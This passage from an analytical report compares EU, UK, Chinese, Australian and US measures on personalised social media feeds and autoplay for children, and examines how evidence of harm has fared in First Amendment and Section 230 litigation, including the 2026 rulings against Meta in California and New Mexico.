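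The European Commission, which enforces the Digital Services Act against the largest platforms, has moved closer to setting defaults for children. Its July 2025 guidelines on Article 28 advise platforms to turn off autoplay and push notifications by default. They also advise giving more weight to what children say they want than to what they click or watch, so that children are less likely to be shown one harmful post after another. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission uses them to judge whether a platform complies.

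These guidelines come closer than the other official measures described here to making users' stated preferences a ranking goal. They also fit the evidence from test accounts fairly well, because a recommender that gave less weight to how long users linger on a post should be slower to fill a feed with posts about depression. But it might still recommend harmful posts to a child who asked for them.

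### The Commission against TikTok and Meta

In February 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary view that TikTok's design broke the Digital Services Act. It objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender, and found that TikTok had not properly assessed the risk of compulsive use. It also considered TikTok's time limits too easy for teenagers to dismiss. It suggested that TikTok phase out infinite scroll, adapt its recommender and introduce effective breaks, including at night. TikTok rejected the findings.

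The Commission announced a similar finding against Facebook and Instagram on 10 July, reported in *EU says Facebook and Instagram's 'addictive' design is illegal* (Moon, 2026). Despite that headline, this finding is also preliminary. Both companies can respond before the Commission makes a final decision, which could bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

The Commission said it had examined TikTok's internal data and documents, reviewed scientific research and interviewed experts on behavioural addiction. This is broader evidence than American legislators have offered. But the Commission assessed several features together, and it does not need to show how much harm the recommender does by itself, because a platform breaches Articles 34 and 35 if it fails to assess or reduce a serious risk. A final decision could therefore change the default for adults as well as children without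 establishing whether ranking, scrolling or notifications do the most harm.

### The call for a "youth mode"

Four days after the finding against Meta, news reports covered a demand by members of the European Parliament, through its culture committee, for a "youth mode" on social media. The reports attributed the demand to the EU, but it did not come from the Commission or the EU as a whole. The South China Morning Post's *EU demands ‘youth mode’ to protect children from addictive social media features* (2026) explains below its headline that the members wanted a version of each platform for children without addictive features or targeted advertising. The features of concern included infinite scroll, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations.

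A committee's call has no legal force. A youth mode would also work as a default only if children's accounts started in it, rather than somebody having to turn it on. An expert report published the day before the call also recommended making platforms safe by design. Sandro Ruotolo, a member of the Parliament, argued that the responsibility lies with the companies that design and run the platforms. That view about who should bear the burden would be reasonable even if the evidence about ranking were weak.

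The Commission could put such a mode into the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law scheduled for proposal in the last quarter of 2026. The plan covers addictive design, manipulative interfaces and other practices. The Commission's main evidence so far is a 2024 review of consumer law, which estimated that harmful online practices cost EU consumers at least €7.9 billion a year. That estimate covers far more than social media and does not show the cost of engagement ranking.

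### Britain, China and Australia

Britain has had a default rule longer than any of these places. Since September 2021, its data protection regulator has expected online services that children are likely to use to switch profiling off by default. A service can leave profiling on if it shows a compelling reason that takes account of the child's best interests, but it must then protect the child from harmful recommendations. Children in Britain still get personalised feeds on the main platforms, so the exception is evidently broad in practice. The regulator justifies the rule mainly by children's rights over their data, an argument that doesn't require evidence that ranking harms them.

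British codes that took effect in July 2025 still allow personalised feeds, but Ofcom expects risky services to keep posts that promote suicide, self-harm or eating disorders out of children's recommendations. This targets the danger found in the test-account audits more precisely than an unpersonalised feed would, since a child could still get personalised football videos. However, it depends on platforms recognising the harmful posts, which are often ambiguous.

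Since March 2022, China has required platforms to let all users turn off personalised recommendations, but users have to choose to do so. Chinese regulators have also designed a "minor mode" with default time limits that rise with the child's age, up to two hours a day for the oldest. A parent normally has to switch the mode on, so the limits mostly protect children whose parents do so.

Australia bans accounts for under-16s on the main platforms. *California has banned personalised feeds for under-16s* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Australia is also consulting on whether platforms should prompt users to switch ranking off. A prompt would leave ranking on by default, but it might lead some users to change a setting they would not otherwise look for.

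### Two proposals for a better default

Moehring and colleagues propose the most detailed alternative to an unpersonalised default, a feed ranked for long-term value. They rely on evidence about ranking itself, including platforms' experiments with surveys and quality scores. That evidence supports their proposal more directly than research on screen time supports California's law, but it comes mostly from adults. No government has yet required such a default, so nobody knows how platforms would behave under one.

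People vs Big Tech's *Safe by Default*, a campaign briefing drafted by the Polish digital rights group Panoptykon, proposes that default feeds on the largest platforms no longer use interests inferred from what people watch or click. These feeds would rank posts using only information that users had provided for that purpose, such as a list of interests or a tap on "show me less". They would favour relevance, credibility and approval from people who usually disagree with each other. The campaign also wants to end infinite scroll, autoplay and default notifications. It accepts that the changes could cause new harms and asks platforms to test them before introducing them.

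The campaign cites an internal Facebook finding that the company's recommendations accounted for 64% of new members of extremist groups. This finding concerns the recommender system that suggests groups to join, so changing the order of posts in the feed would not necessarily affect it. The figure also includes people who might have found the groups anyway. The campaign's other main example, Amnesty International's test accounts on TikTok, fits the proposal much better, because rewatching a video is the kind of signal the campaign would remove.

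Under SB 976, however, a feed based on a child's declared interests would apparently need a parent's consent, like the ticked list of topics.

### The measures compared

| Measure | Who is covered | What applies by default | Status in December 2026 | Evidence cited, and what it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 976 | Under-18s | No personalised feed without a parent's consent; with consent, one hour a day of it | Age checks due from 1 January 2027; rules unfinished; under challenge | Time spent, sleep and mental health: use in general |
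| California AB 1709 | Under-16s | None: a ban on personalised feeds and autoplay | Signed; due to take effect in January 2027; under challenge | Company documents: design, including ranking. Brain and mental health studies: use |
| New York SAFE for Kids Act | Under-18s | No personalised feed or night-time notifications about it without a parent's consent | Takes effect 25 January 2027 | Claim that feeds add time: ranking, but no study named. Mental health: use |
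| New York SAFE for All bill | All users | None: an off switch | In committee in January 2026 | Time spent and depression: use |
| Proposed Meta settlement | Under-18s on Facebook and Instagram | Two hours a day and a night-time block, unless a parent lifts them | Announced August 2026; subject to court approval | States' allegations of compulsive use: design as a whole |
| Virginia's time limit | Under-16s | One hour a day per app, unless a parent changes it | Start date 1 January 2026; challenged in court | None in the statute |
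| EU Digital Services Act, Article 38 | All users of the largest platforms | None: a feed without profiling as an option | In force | No studies in the recitals |
| EU guidelines on minors | Under-18s | Children's stated wishes count for more than behaviour; autoplay and push notifications off | Published July 2025; not binding | Risk of runs of harmful posts: ranking |
| Commission cases against TikTok and Meta | All users | None yet; a decision could change several features | Preliminary findings of February and July 2026 | For TikTok, internal data, research and experts: several features together |
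| European Parliament committee's "youth mode" | Children | Addictive features off, if accounts start in the mode | Call of July 2026; no legal force | Concern about several features, including ranking |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Consumers | Not yet settled | Proposal scheduled for late 2026 | Cost of harmful online practices: much wider than ranking |
| UK data protection code | Under-18s | Profiling off, unless there is a compelling reason | In effect since September 2021 | Mainly children's data rights |
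| UK online safety codes | Under-18s | No suicide, self-harm or eating-disorder posts in recommendations | In effect since July 2025 | Risk from harmful recommendations: ranking |
| China's minor mode | Under-18s whose parents turn it on | Daily time limits by age | In use | Concern about overuse: use |
| *Better Feeds* | Minors in the US; all users elsewhere | Ranking for long-term value; unpersonalised for minors where data is lacking | Proposal | Platform experiments: ranking, mostly among adults |
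| *Safe by Default* | All users of the largest platforms | No behavioural profiling; ranking for relevance and credibility | Proposal | Facebook group suggestions and TikTok test accounts: recommender systems |

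## How has the evidence fared in court?

Technology companies have sued to stop several of these laws, while states, school districts and families have sued the companies over harm to users. The evidence of harm has had little effect on the challenges to the laws, because judges have mostly asked whether a feed is speech. Judges and juries have had to weigh that evidence in the lawsuits against the companies, but they have judged whole apps rather than ranking alone.

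### How much proof the First Amendment requires

The First Amendment to the US Constitution stops the government from restricting freedom of speech without a good enough reason. How good the reason must be depends on how a court classifies the restriction:

| What the law does | Test | What the state has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Restricts speech because of its content | Strict scrutiny | A compelling aim, and no less restrictive way to achieve it |
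| Restricts speech whatever its content | Intermediate scrutiny | An important aim, and a rule that does not burden much more speech than it needs to |
| Does not restrict speech | Rational basis | Some conceivable legitimate reason |

Strict scrutiny is very hard to satisfy with the kind of research that legislators usually cite. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), California defended a ban on selling violent video games to children with psychological studies. The Supreme Court struck down the ban because the studies showed correlations and small effects but did not prove that the games made children aggressive. The majority held that California bore the risk of uncertainty, so ambiguous proof was not enough. Most of the findings behind SB 976 would probably fail the same test, since they are also largely correlations.

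How strong a state's evidence must be depends partly on whether the court treats ranking as speech. Under intermediate scrutiny, a legislature may draw reasonable inferences from incomplete evidence, so the experiments with feeds might be enough to support a claim that personalised ranking makes people spend longer on an app. If a law does not restrict speech at all, the state needs hardly any evidence.

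The Supreme Court left that argument open in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about Florida and Texas laws that limited how platforms moderate posts. The majority said that a platform expresses itself when it applies its own standards to decide which posts to include and how to arrange them. But it did not address feeds that respond only to what users do online.

### The Ninth Circuit in 2025

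NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, challenged California's SB 976 soon after it passed. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, left most of the law in place. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, Judge Ryan Nelson (2025) wrote that an algorithm is more likely to be expressive the more it carries out human editorial directions, and that an algorithm that only gives users what they appear to want probably isn't expressive.

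A court therefore has to know how each feed works. NetChoice had dozens of members but described the workings of only three of their platforms, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. The judges held that it could not challenge the feed rules on its members' behalf. They also held that it had not shown the rules to be unconstitutional in enough cases to strike them down for everyone. They did not have to decide whether personalised feeds harm children.

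The judges did rule on two other defaults for minors, which they treated very differently from each other. They applied strict scrutiny to the rule that hid like counts, because it stopped platforms from conveying a particular piece of information. The rule failed because California could instead have encouraged platforms to offer voluntary filters and taught families about them.

Evidence about defaults might have answered that objection, but more evidence that like counts harm children would not have. In the Meta figures quoted by Massachusetts, hardly anyone asked to hide like counts, but about a third of users kept them hidden when that was the default. The Supreme Court was not persuaded by a similar argument in *United States v. Playboy* (2000). Fewer than 0.5% of cable subscribers had asked their provider to block sexually explicit channels, and the Court replied that people might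 not have known about the option or might not have wanted it, an ambiguity that also affects research on feeds.

The rule making minors' accounts private survived. The judges used intermediate scrutiny, a less demanding test, because the rule applied regardless of a post's content. Nelson reasoned that children who cannot seek the approval of a worldwide audience will logically spend less time on the app. He cited no experiment to support this, and the test did not require one.

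### "Merely a mirror"

Meta, TikTok and Google then sued separately, each giving details of its own feeds. On 5 August 2026, Judge Edward Davila of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused to suspend SB 976's feed provisions while the cases continue.

The companies argued that a personalised feed expresses a message, roughly "we think you will find this interesting". Davila replied that the companies use a model to predict what will keep each user engaged, and do not themselves decide what is interesting. He described the feed as "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". By this reasoning, a platform expresses the view that hate speech is bad when it removes hate speech, but expresses no view about cats when it fills someone's feed with cat videos.

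The companies also pointed out that their employees design the algorithms and choose the goals. Davila did not think that choosing to maximise engagement was itself an expressive message. He treated other goals the same way, including the "long-term user satisfaction" that a YouTube executive said the company's recommender was optimised for. He focused on the feed's use of predictions about the individual, which is also what matters in SB 976.

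Davila summarised the legislature's findings and the Surgeon General's concerns as background but never assessed them. Once he had decided that the companies were unlikely to prove that their feeds were speech, California did not have to justify the law. *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in June the state's lawyers told the court about a girl who had passed out after her feed showed her the "blackout challenge". The outcome would have been the same if they had not mentioned her. The ruling is a victory for the law, but it is not evidence that legislators were right or wrong about the harm.

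It is also preliminary, and Davila noted that further facts could still show the provisions to be unconstitutional. Later in August he refused to block them during the companies' appeal, reasoning that complying would not cause the companies irreparable harm, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026). On 10 September the companies urged the Ninth Circuit to step in, according to MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026).

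California's reply of 6 October made the evidence of harm central again. MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026) quotes the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, as arguing that personalised feeds are "habit-forming, addictive, and cause an array of harms to children". If the appeals judges decide that the feeds are speech, California will have to support that claim. It could cite decent evidence that personalised feeds increase use, though mostly from adults. It would struggle to find a study showing that personalisation itself causes an array of harms to children.

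### Is a prediction an opinion?

Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* argues that a judgment about what a reader will like is an opinion, and therefore speech. Tabloids and pulp publishers choose material because they expect it to excite customers, and nobody thinks they lose their rights for lacking a moral purpose. I think this is the best objection to the ruling. A bookseller who recommends a thriller because the customer bought the last three is surely speaking, even if she thinks the series is bad.

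Davila's best answer is that the bookseller picks the book herself. On a large platform, no employee sees the feed that a given teenager gets, or has any view about what is in it. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised this doubt in *Moody* when she asked what follows if an algorithm just presents whatever it predicts the user will like. EPIC, whose brief Davila cited several times, similarly distinguishes removing hate speech from maximising engagement without regard to content. But someone at the company chose the rule that produces the feed, and it isn't obvious why that choice should count for less than the bookseller's.

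Techdirt also denies that moderation and ranking are separate, because platforms often use their ranking systems to demote a post they dislike instead of deleting it, as Facebook does with "borderline" material. That is true, but it is less of a problem for SB 976 than it seems. A platform can demote a borderline post in everyone's feed without using any data about the viewer, so an unpersonalised feed could keep all of those demotions.

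Its broadest warning is that the government could now dictate what platforms recommend and reorder search results. The danger is real if courts say only that ranking is not speech. Still, SB 976 does not require platforms to favour particular posts. A law that ordered them to promote the president's supporters would discriminate by viewpoint, which the First Amendment forbids even for some kinds of speech it otherwise does not protect.

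*California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights* (Mackey, 2026) describes a brief that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, filed with the Center for Democracy & Technology and the Wikimedia Foundation. The groups focus on the rights of teenagers rather than companies, and argue that the law stops young people from using tools that help them find speech. Davila had rejected a similar argument because minors can still search, but searching works only for someone who knows what to look for. A 15-year-old with a rare illness, for example, can search for the illness but not for a creator she has never heard of.

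Parental consent does not fully answer this. In *Brown*, the majority said that laws requiring such consent impose the government's authority, "subject only to a parental veto". But the video game law in that case kept the games themselves from children unless a parent bought them, whereas SB 976 leaves every post on the platform.

The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, also raises minors' speech rights and objects to Davila's narrow reading of *Moody*. AEI says he decided that companies have no First Amendment rights when they feed users what they predict users want. Eric Goldman, a law professor, had already called the reading of *Moody* in Davila's 2024 ruling "problematic". Techdirt also disputes the science, but none of these critics needs to show that feeds are harmless, because California bears the burden of proof if ranking is speech.

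### The challenges to AB 1709

Meta, TikTok and Google are also challenging AB 1709, California's ban on personalised feeds and autoplay for under-16s. If the Ninth Circuit agrees with Davila that a personalised feed is not speech, the main part of that law should be fairly safe from a First Amendment challenge. The autoplay ban would need separate analysis, because a platform can autoplay videos without personalising them.

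If the appeals judges disagree with him, AB 1709 will be harder to defend than SB 976. Parents cannot lift the ban in AB 1709, so the companies can cite California's own SB 976 as a less restrictive alternative. Meta already argues that its proposed two-hour limit would be better than the ban. The state would then need evidence that parental consent or a time limit protects under-16s less well than removing personalisation altogether, and researchers have not compared these measures. The state could defend the age limit more easily, since younger children are less able to control their use. That is a reason to protect them, but it doesn't show which measure works.

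### Section 230

The second legal barrier is Section 230, a 1996 federal statute that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided. If a user posts a libel on Facebook, the victim can sue the user but generally not Facebook. People who sue over harm from feeds therefore argue that the design, not the posts, injured them.

Courts accept this argument more readily for some features than for others. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let parents sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed, because Snap had built the filter itself. Ranking is harder to challenge because arranging other people's posts is much of what a publisher does. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who oversees the federal lawsuits by families, school districts and states, ruled in 2023 that Section 230 barred claims treating engagement-driven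 algorithms and endless feeds as defective products, but she let claims about missing parental controls and weak age checks continue. She later applied similar limits to the school districts' claims for the disruption and counselling costs they blame on social media.

A company can still face a claim that it failed to warn people about features it knew were dangerous. This gives plaintiffs a reason to focus on what companies knew and said, even when they think the algorithm caused the harm, and it makes internal documents unusually important.

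Meta tried to end the federal litigation before trial. Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins* reports that the Ninth Circuit refused to hear its appeal at that stage, because Section 230 can be a defence to liability but does not make a company immune from being sued. Companies may therefore have to hand over documents and go through a trial even if the statute ultimately protects them. The states' trial led to a proposed settlement with Meta rather than a finding on the evidence.

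First Amendment and Section 230 defences can also conflict. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a case over the death of a ten-year-old girl who had tried the blackout challenge, a federal appeals court in Philadelphia held that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's recommendations because they were the company's own expression and the law covers only other people's speech. *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, a commentary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, argues that platforms that lose Section 230 protection in this way should gain First Amendment protection, but notes that Davila's ruling casts doubt on whether courts will agree.

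Together, the two rulings would leave ranking without protection from either Section 230 or the First Amendment, because it would count as TikTok's own speech when a parent sues but as nobody's speech when California legislates. A platform could fairly object to this. It could also quote Davila, who agreed with California that the feeds act as "dumb pipes" for other people's posts, since that is roughly the role Section 230 protects.

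### The Los Angeles jury

On 25 March 2026, a state court in Los Angeles delivered the first verdict on whether social media design had injured an individual user. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M., said that she had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, had become addicted, and had suffered worse depression and suicidal thoughts as a result. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, leaving Meta and YouTube as the defendants.

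The jurors found that both companies had been negligent in designing or operating their platforms, and that this negligence was a substantial factor in harming the plaintiff. They also found that both companies knew, or should have known, that their platforms were dangerous for minors and failed to give an adequate warning. They awarded $3 million in compensation, 70% of it from Meta, and another $3 million in punitive damages. Both companies rejected the verdict.

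YouTube argued that it was a video service rather than social media, and Meta blamed the plaintiff's troubled home life. The jurors could accept much of what Meta said about her family and still find the company liable, because a "substantial factor" need not be the only cause or even the main one. The verdict is compatible with the small average effects found in experiments, because it concerns one person who may have been far more vulnerable than most.

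Because of Section 230, the judge told the jurors not to hold the companies responsible for the content of the posts and videos the plaintiff saw. That limited the case to design, but her lawyers challenged infinite scroll, autoplay and notifications as well as recommendations, and the jurors did not have to say how much each had contributed to the harm. They could have reached the same verdict even if they thought the order of the posts made no difference.

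### The New Mexico judgment

The day before, a jury in New Mexico had reached a verdict against Meta on a different question. The state accused the company of misleading the public about the risks of its platforms. To count the violations, jurors had to estimate how many under-18s in the state had used the platforms because nobody had properly informed them of the risks, or would have stayed away if informed. They settled on 75,000 and chose the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. The verdict concerned what Meta had disclosed, so the jurors did not have to decide how many teenagers the platforms had made ill.

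That question went to Judge Bryan Biedscheid of the New Mexico First Judicial District Court, who heard further evidence in May without a jury. On 6 August, the day after Davila's ruling, he found that Meta's platforms were a substantial cause of a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the rights of the whole community. Using an analogy Meta had introduced, he compared the platforms to a factory and the harm to children to its pollution. He ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, mostly to treat young people.

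Biedscheid found that Meta had designed features to optimise engagement and that these "were and are harmful to teenagers". This is the clearest finding of harm in the rulings described here, and he made it after hearing experts from both sides. But it covers the features as a group. To support it, he cited testimony by Arvind Narayanan, an expert on social media algorithms, that Meta ranks teenagers' feeds for engagement, and testimony by the psychiatrist Anna Lembke that children's developing brains make them especially vulnerable. Neither piece of testimony measures how changing only the ranking would affect teenagers.

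He didn't think the law required such a measurement. Meta's experts thought causation was unproven, but he considered their approach too restrictive because it left out much of the evidence. He accepted Zachary Ward's estimates of the harm, but added that, even without such figures, engagement optimisation was highly likely to increase anxiety, depression and lost sleep. His examples of engagement optimisation included counting likes and encouraging use at all hours, and a platform could do both with a chronological feed.

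Meta also argued that poverty, abuse and other problems were harming the state's teenagers. Biedscheid answered with the "eggshell plaintiff" rule, under which someone who injures an unusually fragile person is responsible for the full injury. In court, other causes do not excuse a company that made matters worse, but they are the main reason for researchers to doubt how much worse it made them. The court and the researchers can both be right, because a judge has to decide a case on the evidence available, while researchers can wait for more.

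### What Meta has to change

The orders apply to users under 18 in New Mexico and last five years, although the clock can stop during appeals:

| Feature | What the judge ordered |
|---|---|
| Accounts | Private by default on Instagram; only a parent's consent, or proof that the minor is legally independent, can change this |
| Like counts | Hidden by default unless a parent agrees to show them |
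| Push notifications | None from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m., or during school hours in term time, except for messages from connected users and urgent alerts |
| Time | No more than 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined |
| Suggested accounts | Meta may not recommend a minor's account to an adult who is not already connected to it |
| Autoplay and infinite scroll | No change |
| Ranking of posts | No change |

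The order on like counts is remarkable because the Ninth Circuit had found a similar default in SB 976 likely to be unconstitutional, though that court's rulings do not bind a state court in New Mexico. The disagreement is about what a like count is, rather than how much harm it does. Biedscheid saw like counts as a tool that Meta adds to motivate users, without changing the posts themselves, while the Ninth Circuit saw them as information that the state was suppressing.

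The time limit is a cap rather than a default, because the order does not let parents raise it. Ninety hours a month averages three hours a day, the level in the Surgeon General's best-known statistic, though Biedscheid did not explain the figure. The heaviest 1% of the state's teenage Facebook users spend at least 145 hours on the platform in a 30-day month, so the cap would cut their time there by at least 38%. But because the limit is monthly, a teenager could still spend six hours a day on Instagram for the first half of each month and then switch to TikTok.

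Biedscheid did not restrict autoplay or infinite scroll, although he thought they contributed to compulsive use. Meta was the only company in the case, and he worried that making it remove features its rivals could keep would harm it unfairly. He also thought both features were so closely tied to how content is presented that restricting them would raise First Amendment and Section 230 problems. Meta had itself proposed much of what he ordered to address problematic use, including measures on notifications.

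### Why the judge left the algorithm alone

Narayanan testified that Meta could rank for something other than engagement by aiming for educational goals, giving more weight to safety and well-being, asking users more often what they value, relying less on impulsive behaviour, and measuring value over longer periods. These changes closely resemble what Moehring and colleagues propose. Biedscheid included the testimony in his findings, so he seems to have accepted that Meta chose to rank for engagement.

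He nevertheless refused to order any change to the algorithms' design. He called the state's requests "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable", and said they would interfere unreasonably with Meta's business. He also thought they would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230, because they would directly alter how Meta displays content.

He ordered warnings and education instead of new ranking goals. For their first 30 days, new teenage users will see daily screens on subjects such as "rabbit holes" and how to reset the algorithm. This will help some of them, but few people ever use ranking controls, and a teenager absorbed in a run of sad videos may be the least likely to look for the reset button.

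The one recommendation rule he did impose is measurable in the sense he meant, because anyone can check whether Meta has suggested a 14-year-old's account to a male stranger. Checking whether Meta has "incorporated well-being more closely" would first require deciding what counts as well-being and how close is close enough. Any mandate to optimise for long-term value faces the same serious problem, even if judges agree that engagement ranking is harmful.

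A legislature could reduce the vagueness, for example by requiring platforms to predict users' survey answers and give those predictions enough weight that removing them would change at least three of the first ten posts in a typical feed. An auditor could test that, although a company might still pick a useless survey question. A statute could also bind every large platform, which would remove Biedscheid's worry about singling out Meta. His decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned only the requests in front of him.

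A mandate to rank for another goal would still face the free-speech objection, however precisely it was worded. Davila's ruling gives it only limited support, because the law he upheld removes data about the user from the ranking, and he stressed that it does not make platforms carry any particular message. A mandate would go further by setting the goal platforms must rank for. If that goal were credible news or civil debate, the state would be favouring some content over other content, and a court would probably apply strict scrutiny.

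A goal based on users' survey answers has a better chance, because the state would not be choosing the content. If a feed based on clicks only reflects what users want, a feed based on what they say they value should too. The legally safest way to improve the default may therefore be the one that leaves the most to users. But it would do little about political hostility if users on Facebook or Instagram resemble those in the Twitter audit, who were content to see their opponents attacked.
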